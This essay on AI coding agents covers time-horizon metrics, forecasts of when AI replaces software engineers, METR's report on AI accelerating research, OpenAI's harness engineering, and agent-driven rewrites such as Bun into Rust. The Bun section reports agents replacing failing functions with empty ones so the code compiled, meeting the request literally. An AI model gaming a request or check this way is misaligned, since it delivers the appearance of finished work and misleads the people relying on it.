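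OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives figures on its own researchers' use of agents. In October, without anyone stepping in, agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed in between, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate.

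METR's curve, drawn through the middle of each of the two October ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, though the 80% figure lies far from either data point.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such in-house figures from OpenAI and Google with benchmark horizons. METR hasn't measured all the models involved, so he estimates their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. At 80% success, his benchmark horizons for matching models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. When he instead uses the best model available on September 1, the benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times as long as Google's.

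Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated from the published success rates, so the in-house side of the comparison looks sound. The 26.7 hours is more doubtful. If GPT-6 Astra's working week is a 50% horizon, and 50% horizons are eight times as long as 80% horizons, as usual, then its 80% horizon is about five hours, or 25 times the OpenAI figure. A gap of 25 to 40 times is therefore easier to defend than one of 133 or more.

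Naam lists three replies he has received. First, the index may be a poor way to estimate horizons, though this would mostly affect the larger ratios. Second, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, but it hasn't published comparable data. Third, researchers may ask for some things that nobody could do. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so the in-house horizon at 80% could look very short even for an excellent agent. Impossible requests matter less at 50%, where the gap is also smaller, at 40 hours against 2.2, or about 18-fold.

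The gap matters more if it is growing. If in-house horizons lengthen as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap is a delay of five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. On METR's curve, the published success rates imply that the 80% horizon also grew slowly over a longer period, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, while the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. Two data points per month are too few to rely on, and the mix of tasks was changing. If the pattern is real, the length of real work that agents can attempt is growing quickly, but the length they can complete without an engineer checking the result is growing much more slowly.

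## Forecasts of when AI will replace software engineers

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has published dates for a milestone it calls the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group shows its calculations, so others can change the inputs and see how the date changes.

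### From a trend to a date

The group's model tracks effective compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes this as the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A company that doubles its training compute and makes its algorithms twice as efficient has quadrupled its effective compute. Forecasting a date with the model requires an estimate of how much effective compute it would take to build an automated coder.

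It originally got that figure from METR's time horizons. Someone picks the horizon at which agents could replace the engineers, and the trend gives the effective compute needed to reach it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer can change the forecast date a lot.

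In August 2026 they therefore added a measure called coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so uplift minus 1 is the part that AI adds. The simplest version of the method assumes that this part doubles at regular intervals:

months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

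Daniel Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and a needed uplift of 20. The part that AI adds then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Needed uplift is 32 | September 2028 |
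| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | March 2030 |

The needed uplift is a guess, but the forecast depends little on it, because raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling. Today's uplift and the doubling time matter much more, and the evidence for both is poor.

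Kokotajlo used 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's uplift. That figure comes from a METR study that found a range of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believes is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April and got a much higher average of 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this number is very unlikely to be literally true. It would mean that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings. METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, its framing, and people's poor judgment of how much AI speeds them up.

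The doubling time comes largely from the same kind of survey. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, one of 4. The part that AI adds therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest model was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo raised it to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. As they point out, the doubling time would still be right if staff always exaggerated by the same proportion, but people may well exaggerate more when they have just received a much better model.

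Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland then adjust the model's output for everything else they believe. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could. They were somewhat encouraged that time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue all led to similar dates. But their medians were still more than two years apart, even though they had built the model together and had the same evidence.

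### From late 2029 to 2027

The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario named after the year they thought most likely for the arrival of AI that can do nearly all mental work, though their median dates were later. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. He moved it to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August.

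The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. At that milestone, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The researcher's job is harder than the automated coder's because it includes deciding which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo's August forecasts had put the researcher about a year after the coder. If the coder does come first, it should also arrive by the end of 2027.

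They changed their minds mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. Their model assumes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and that research produces better AI. The report suggested that this loop was already running much faster than they had expected.

### AI speeding up AI research

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that between August and October 2026 a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models. Most members concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or three times that rate wouldn't have surprised them.

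The public part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), this score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. The estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which may make its later progress look more impressive than it was.

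It is even harder to work out how much of this acceleration AI caused. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. It tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said they were trying far more ideas now that each no longer takes a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

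Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR could say where the important gaps were, but acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic may have good commercial reasons for removing the evidence, and METR kept control of its conclusions. Still, the published numbers alone are good evidence of some acceleration and fairly weak evidence that it is twofold.

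The exact figure matters because a small change in the pace of progress implies a large change in how much AI helps researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that because training compute is growing about as fast as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates a labour uplift of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

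At the bottom of METR's range, overall progress goes 1.3 times as fast. That requires algorithms to improve about 1.5 times as fast, which takes a labour uplift of only 2 to 2.6. In the simple formula above, an uplift of 10 in November 2026 gives an automated coder in April 2027, while an uplift of 2.3 gives June 2028, so METR's uncertainty about the pace shifts the date by more than a year. This calculation assumes that AI speeds up coding no more than the rest of research, which is probably too cautious.

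Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's central figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They haven't settled why the model was wrong. For now they keep only the simulated futures that match the new figure, which gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. The median is later if they also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

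The methods aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several start from METR's report or from Anthropic's figures on its own staff and automation, so a mistake about Anthropic would move most of the dates together. A result to which the model gave such a low probability could also mean that 1.7 is too high.

### The case for later dates

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in late November. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

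Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly in how much they believe in the feedback loop. The fast scenario requires AI to keep finding better ways to use a roughly fixed stock of computing power and data, and these gains have to continue through many factors of ten. He thinks the evidence is too thin to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo replied that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. After that, he expects remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, to disappear fairly quickly.

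Forethought, a research organisation, has examined two things that could slow the loop. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training each new model can take months. Forethought finds plausible ways around both, since better algorithms also make experiments and training runs need less computing power. Erdil's objection still stands, because a plausible workaround is not yet evidence that the loop will go on for long.

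In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the extra progress, but he thinks more computing power for experiments probably helped. If so, Cotra's estimate of the labour uplift is too high, since part of the progress came from more machines. He also stresses that METR studied only AI research, so its report doesn't address a common argument for slow progress, that a lack of data from other fields will hold AI back.

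These objections apply less to the automated coder than to the later milestones. Erdil's forecast of 2040 is for the automation of everything, and someone could accept it and still expect an AI company to prefer agents to engineers by 2028. AI gets the most practice and the quickest feedback in programming. But Tadepalli's point about other fields applies to programmers outside AI companies. An agent can learn to speed up a training run by trying thousands of versions and timing them, but it can't learn a hospital's billing rules that way.

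Even people who follow the same evidence closely give very different odds. In *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put full automation by the same date at a little under 30%, after nearly doubling his estimate. Clark knows more than Greenblatt about Anthropic's unreleased models, but he also has a stake in the company.

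### How earlier forecasts turned out

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That had not happened by September 2025. In June 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. Anthropic said in its October 2026 securities filing, according to Infobae, that the share had passed 90% in September. On these figures, Amodei's prediction was about a year too early even for Anthropic, which has better access to Claude than anyone else and strong reasons to use it, and it was further off for the world's code as a whole.

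Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon erred in the other direction. She changed her mind after Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was persuaded partly because the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is well above 24 hours and well below 100, so she may have overcorrected.

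Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, both his forecast and the AI Futures Project's August model underestimated the speedup. In August, the group thought events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario. By November, it calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

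Amodei predicted how much code people would let AI write, and his forecast was too early. The other forecasts, which covered what AI could do on measurable tasks or how much it would speed up research, were mostly too late. There are too few cases here for a firm rule. But the date when companies stop needing programmers depends on both what AI can do and how much people let it do, so the recent capability forecasts being too slow is not enough reason to move every forecast earlier.

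### Why a company might keep its engineers

*November Inflection* (2026) describes how its author, a programmer for almost four decades, stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 and has since shipped plenty of software written by AI. But the author still decides what to ask for and whether the result is any good, so the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence about whether programming experience still matters.

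Anthropic reported in its filing that its engineers each produced more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that they increasingly direct and review the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had warned that an earlier, eightfold increase was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In an informal poll, Anthropic staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR estimated that the pace at which Anthropic's models improve had risen about twofold. Much of the extra code must therefore be worth less than the old code, or something other than writing code must be holding the company back. In either case, there is still work for people who can judge which code is worth having.

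Even the automated coder wouldn't settle the question, because the AI Futures Project defines it by comparing a company that has AI and no engineers with one that has engineers and no AI, while real companies can have both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's software work is worth $10 billion a year with AI alone, $1 billion with engineers alone and $11 billion with both. The company has passed the milestone, because its work is worth more with AI alone than with engineers alone. But the engineers still add $1 billion a year to what AI produces alone, so if they cost $500 million a year, the company is better off keeping them.

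A company that dismissed everyone with the title of software engineer would still have its researchers, many of whom can program. It could rely on them to read code, design systems and find out why a training run failed. The superhuman researcher comes closer to removing the need for that knowledge, although its definition also compares AI alone with people alone.

AI companies are unusual employers. They have models that nobody else can use yet, and can use far more computing power on each problem than an ordinary firm would. They also build much of the software their agents work on, so they can change it to suit the agents. A bank that buys the same model a year later still has its old payment system and its own rules about who may approve a change. But people who can't program could be making some of the simpler software they need long before any AI company reaches the milestone.

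A forecast of when the automated coder will arrive doesn't predict when programming knowledge will become unnecessary. To find out whether that has happened, a company would have to compare agents working alone with the same agents working under good engineers. The company could do without the engineers if their improvements to the software were no longer worth more than the engineers cost.

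## OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

OpenAI has run roughly half of that comparison. For five months, a small team of experienced engineers directed agents on one product and wrote none of its code. Nobody had the same agents build the product without engineers, so we have to infer the engineers' contribution from what they did.

### Five months without typing code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), written by an engineer on the team, is the main account of the project. The repository (the folder that holds a program's files and their history) was empty until late August 2025. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then generated the first files from a few existing templates. It also wrote everything else, including the tests, the documentation, the internal tools and the instructions for Codex itself. Five months later the repository held about a million lines. The team, which grew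 from three engineers to seven, had merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product.

The team estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. But nobody built a hand-written version to compare, and it would probably have been much shorter. The million lines include documentation, tools, and replacements for parts of public libraries that were hard for Codex to work with.

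In the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo says that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than he would have been alone. When Codex couldn't build a feature, the engineers split it into smaller pieces that Codex could manage and asked which tool or piece of information it had lacked, rather than writing the code themselves.

The product is a desktop app, and Lopopolo agreed in the interview that it doesn't need to be as reliable as infrastructure. A person still decides when to prepare a release and approves a trial run of the app before it goes out.

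### The parts of the harness

The engineers first tried putting all their guidance into one large file, AGENTS.md, which the harness loads for every task. The file took up space that Codex needed for the task and the code. It presented so many rules as important that none stood out. Outdated rules stayed in it, and no program could easily check one long block of prose for gaps or errors.

The team cut the file to about 100 lines and made it a table of contents. It points to a folder of design decisions, plans, product specifications and known technical debt, and Codex opens only the documents a task requires. Automatic checks look for broken links and missing sections. An agent regularly searches for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

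The folder also covers things a new colleague would pick up in conversation. One document lists the team, the customers and the plans for the next twelve months. Seven people with a new product can write most of this down, though a company with decades of unwritten knowledge would find it much harder.

For each change, Codex can start a separate copy of the app. It can click through this copy to reproduce a reported bug, record a video of the failure, fix the code and record a second video of the app working. Each copy has its own logs and performance measurements, which Codex can search. An engineer can ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure whether it does. Some Codex runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep.

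The code has a strict structure. Each business area has six layers, from basic data types up to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. This keeps the parts from becoming so entangled that a change to one can break any other. Programs called linters reject code that violates the structure, and their error messages include instructions for Codex to fix it. Lopopolo says teams usually put off such an architecture until they have hundreds of engineers.

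Agents do most of the reviewing. Codex checks its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they have no more objections. At first the writing agent accepted every comment, and some reviews kept repeating without reaching a conclusion. According to Latent Space, the engineers then told the reviewing agents to favour merging and raise only important problems, and they let the writing agent postpone or dispute comments. People mostly look at code after it is merged, if at all. They still review complex plans and interface definitions beforehand, according to ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), because a mistake there spreads to everything that agents build from them.

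The last part is cleaning up bad code, which spreads because Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository. The engineers used to spend every Friday removing it, but that wasn't enough. Over the project, each engineer merged an average of 17 or 18 pull requests a week, or more than 11,000 lines, which is too much to read carefully in one day. So the team turned its recurring complaints into written rules. The aim, Lopopolo said in Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), was never to give the same feedback twice. Background agents now look for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can approve in under a minute.

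### Could a beginner have built it?

The team's reliability document requires a timeout on every network call, because a program waiting for data from another machine can otherwise wait for ever. When a missing timeout set off an alert, Lopopolo had Codex add it and write the general rule into the document, where reviewing agents can apply it to later changes. Someone who had never heard of timeouts would have seen the app freeze, and Codex could have explained why, but they might not have thought to turn one repair into a rule for all network calls. They could still have found such rules by asking Codex, after every failure, what rule would have prevented it, but each kind of failure would have had to happen first.

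That method wouldn't have produced the layers in time. Entangled code causes problems gradually, and by the time changes keep breaking one another, fixing it means reorganising much of the program. Lopopolo says the hardest reorganisations are among the tasks where he still has to help Codex most. He had worked at Stripe, Snowflake and Citadel, and had led developer productivity for 350 engineers at the payments company Brex, so he had seen how large codebases become entangled. A beginner who asked Codex for a good architecture might well have got a sensible one, but would have had little reason to keep enforcing it when it blocked a change that seemed to work.

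One of the clean-up rules forbids guessing the form of data. If another service sends a customer's age and Codex assumes that it is always a number, the code works until one record says "unknown". Under the team's rule, the program must check data where it enters, or get it through a library that guarantees its form. This rule is probably the hardest of the three for a beginner to come up with, because it requires recognising, in code that still works, a habit that will cause trouble later.

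In one case, though, the engineers managed without the relevant expertise. GPT-5.3 didn't wait as long for slow commands as its predecessor did, so the team decided that building the app from its source code must take less than a minute. Within a week they tried four build systems and kept the one that was fast enough. Lopopolo says he has little experience with this kind of build, but he didn't need it because he could compare the systems by timing them. He did know from earlier jobs that build times grow unless someone keeps them short, which is why he thought the problem was worth a week of work.

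So a beginner with Codex could probably have built the parts of the harness that have a measurable goal, and could have added others after something broke. The parts that prevent damage nobody can see yet would have been much harder for a beginner to build. The experiment is good evidence that a capable team doesn't need to write code, and fair evidence that it doesn't need to read every change. But everyone on the team understood programming, so the experiment isn't evidence that a team could do without that understanding.

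### What the team doesn't know

Lopopolo says the team doesn't know whether a program written entirely by agents will keep a coherent architecture over years. He also warns that Codex's ability to take a feature from request to merge depends heavily on this repository's structure and tools, so others shouldn't expect the same without a similar investment, "at least, not yet". In the interview he stressed that the project had no older code to deal with.

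The engineers were also losing track of their own program. A colleague replaced the connection between Codex and the app while Lopopolo was using it, and he didn't notice. He later called this shocking, though it did no harm in this case because the new connection worked better. The team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to keep everyone up to date on the program.

In *Harness Engineering*, published on Martin Fowler's site, Birgitta Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, raises two further doubts. First, OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Second, the measures OpenAI describes all protect the internal quality of the code, and OpenAI does not explain how the team verified that the product does what it should. The second criticism is slightly too harsh, because Codex does operate the app to confirm its repairs. But a video of one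 repaired bug does not show how the product handles cases that nobody tried, and OpenAI published no figures on how many faults reached users.

### Expertise that others can reuse

If experts can put their knowledge into a harness, people without that knowledge might be able to use it. Böckeler notes that most organisations have only two or three main combinations of technologies. She imagines teams choosing from ready-made harnesses, much as they now start a new service from a company template. Her longer article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), describes such a harness as a bundle of guides, which steer an agent before it acts, and sensors, which check the result and help the agent correct itself. But she expects teams to have the same trouble with harnesses that they have with templates, where adapting a copy makes it hard to take in later improvements to the original.

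Some people have already tried a crude version of this by giving a coding agent the link to Lopopolo's article and telling it to make their repository work the same way. Lopopolo calls the results "wildly effective", but neither he nor the interviewers offer any measurements. Tessl reports that new engineers made the OpenAI team faster within two weeks, because Codex already had access to their colleagues' accumulated judgement. Those were trained engineers, so we can't infer from their success how a beginner would do.

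The evidence is better for one component, the skill, a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In *SkillsBench* (2026), curated skills raised success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points in the three set-ups that also tested self-written ones. When an agent wrote the skills and a fresh agent used them, success rates were 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. *SkillGenBench* (2026) also finds that written procedures are valuable but that models have trouble extracting them from raw code and documents.

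That weakness may not last. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) presents a system built to create, test and improve its own skills. On the tasks its skills covered, the system scored 85% with them, 81% with human-written skills and 75% with none. Claude Code and Codex still scored 2.3 and 0.8 points lower, respectively, with their own skills than with human-written ones.

If a borrowed set of instructions can add 20 points, its users don't need all the knowledge of the people who wrote it. Compilers spread expertise in the same way. But harnesses don't yet replace all deep programming knowledge. Böckeler judges that automatic checks reliably catch duplicated code and violations of the architecture, but that neither they nor reviewing agents reliably catch a wrong diagnosis, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood request. No check can establish that a program is correct if nobody has specified what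 it should do. Harnesses are also hardest to build for messy old codebases, which need them most.

### Harnesses that get thinner

Better models could also make much of this captured expertise unnecessary. The main evidence is Cherny's report that Claude Code dropped over 80% of its standing instructions for Opus 5. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) says the cut, which also applied to the model Fable 5, caused no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations.

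One of the deleted rules barred Claude from writing code comments by default and limited any comment to one short line. Anthropic knew that this was wrong for some complicated code, but accepted the rule because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code. Some old rules had also begun to conflict, so a single request could contain instructions both to leave suitable documentation and to add no comments.

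The 80% figure overstates how many instructions the models no longer need, because Anthropic only moved some of them. It put its instructions for verification and code review into skills that Claude loads when needed, and its instructions for using tools into the tools' descriptions. OpenAI's team did much the same when it replaced its large file with a table of contents.

Anthropic advises users to leave out anything Claude can work out from the files, and to write down the traps in their codebase and their team's preferences. Lopopolo similarly expects that a separate program built to restrict Codex might become useless as models improve, while tests and rules inside the repository would stay useful. On this view, the rule about timeouts may soon be unnecessary, since a strong model should add them unprompted. The 800-millisecond limit will still be needed, because a model could not work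 out from programming skill alone how long this team is willing to wait.

The OpenAI team also merged more pull requests after adding a better model to its existing harness. At the end of December, it was merging about 3.5 per engineer per day. The engineers returned from the holidays to GPT-5.2, with no other changes to the repository, and were soon merging five to ten. Tessl reports 70 a week with the later GPT-5.5 and describes this as a rise from 3.5 a week. OpenAI's post gives 3.5 as a daily figure, so the increase was about fourfold rather than twentyfold. Pull requests are a poor measure of value, and the harness also improved between January and June, but the January increase is hard to attribute to anything except the model.

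Someone still has to decide what to delete. According to Huxiu, Cherny's team removes all the instructions and puts them back line by line, measuring the effect of each. He advises users to delete their own instructions every six months and restore one only when the model keeps failing in the same place. This works for people who can recognise the failures, but a user who can't read code will notice a crash and probably miss duplicated code. Willison reports that even the Claude Code team reviews critical changes by hand and relies on automated review mainly for the outer layers of the product.

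### One model, 35 versions of a harness

Researchers can measure how much a harness matters by keeping the model fixed and changing only the software around it. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. They ran their own copy of one Qwen model so that nobody could update it during the study. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks twice, for 3,500 attempts in all. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects.

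The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, averaging 30.5%, with no significant improvement over time. One of the earliest releases had the highest score. Use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for, rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The starting instructions and tool descriptions had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns, each of which resends the whole conversation.

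The 16-point range exaggerates the effect of the harness, because some of it is chance. The two attempts at a task gave different results 12.3% of the time. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, two attempts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one attempt. The average variance is therefore about 0.0615, and a score based on 100 attempts has a standard error of √(0.0615/100), or about 2.5 percentage points. Among 35 identical releases, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about ten points. Changes to the harness probably did affect the results, but by only a few points for a typical release.

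The Qwen model is also small by current standards, and the ten-minute limit on each attempt may have disadvantaged later releases, which took more turns. Tests with other models gave similar results, however. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and found that switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. There were exceptions. The harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Claude Code nor Codex gave Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon than METR's own fairly simple harnesses.

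Token use varies more than scores between harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test in which Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, while the number of tokens the model had to read differed 65-fold.

A harness can make a large difference when the model works under a severe limit. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) allowed a model only 20,480 tokens of text at a time, so a long session soon ran out of room. The model solved 72 of 169 tasks with a harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled, and 43 without these features. This fits the forecast of thinner harnesses, since a model that can take in more text needs less of this help.

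All these studies vary the general-purpose harness that surrounds a model, whereas the OpenAI team mostly added a second, outer harness for one particular program. SWE-bench tasks are also single repairs in codebases that people have maintained, often for years, so they can't show whether layers and regular clean-up keep a million lines of agent-written code in order. There is fairly strong evidence that general advice to agents is losing its value, but nobody has yet tested whether the same is true of the rules that keep a large program organized.

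Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that every harmful change they traced in Qwen Code had passed the project's automatic checks. Qwen Code has more than 300 tests, but they check that the software runs, and none measures how well the agent repairs bugs. If specialists in coding agents can make their own harness worse without noticing, people who hope to borrow an expert's harness and leave it to run will need a way to measure the agent's results before changing the harness or moving it to a new model.

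## Programs rebuilt from a complete specification

An agent can work for days without help if it can reliably check each result, which is possible when a program that does the same job already exists. Three projects from 2026 show how far agents get under those conditions.

Bun, a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. In February, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents had written a C compiler from scratch. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Its main example is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit.

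| | Bun | C compiler | gotree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | early version of Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig; about 780,000 of Rust by July | 100,000 lines of Rust | about 16,000 lines in the original |
| Time | 11 days | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| Cost of the model | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 | $251 |
| Tests passed | all of about 60,000 | 99% on most test suites | 2,000 of 2,001 |
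| Estimate for people | 3 engineers for a year | none given | 1 engineer for 2 to 17 weeks |

The costs don't include the test suites, which took people years to build in the first two cases, or the time of the people who ran the projects.

### One prompt or fifty workflows

Cherny has cited a project, almost certainly the Bun rewrite, as an example of how little instruction a model now needs. According to Huxiu's summary of his talk, a model rewrote a codebase from Zig to Rust in 11 days from a single prompt. But Sumner says he ran about 50 workflows in which agents wrote and reviewed code in a loop, and he gives "Rewrite Bun in Rust. Don't make any mistakes." as an example of what he didn't do.

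He began by discussing with Claude, for about three hours, how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions up as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. Zig leaves this to the programmer, but Rust's compiler requires the information. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them. At the peak, 64 agents were producing about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet. They then fixed some 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests.

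Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing the process when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing a folder interfered with one another's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for all the parts to compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which met the request literally because empty functions compile. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. The tests would probably have exposed the empty functions eventually, but only after the agents had built more on top of them.

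Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He says the tests have to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

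Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel ran, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had built. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, until it had narrowed down the fault. This let each agent look for a different bug. Someone who didn't know that two compilers can each build part of the same program would have been unlikely to think of this method.

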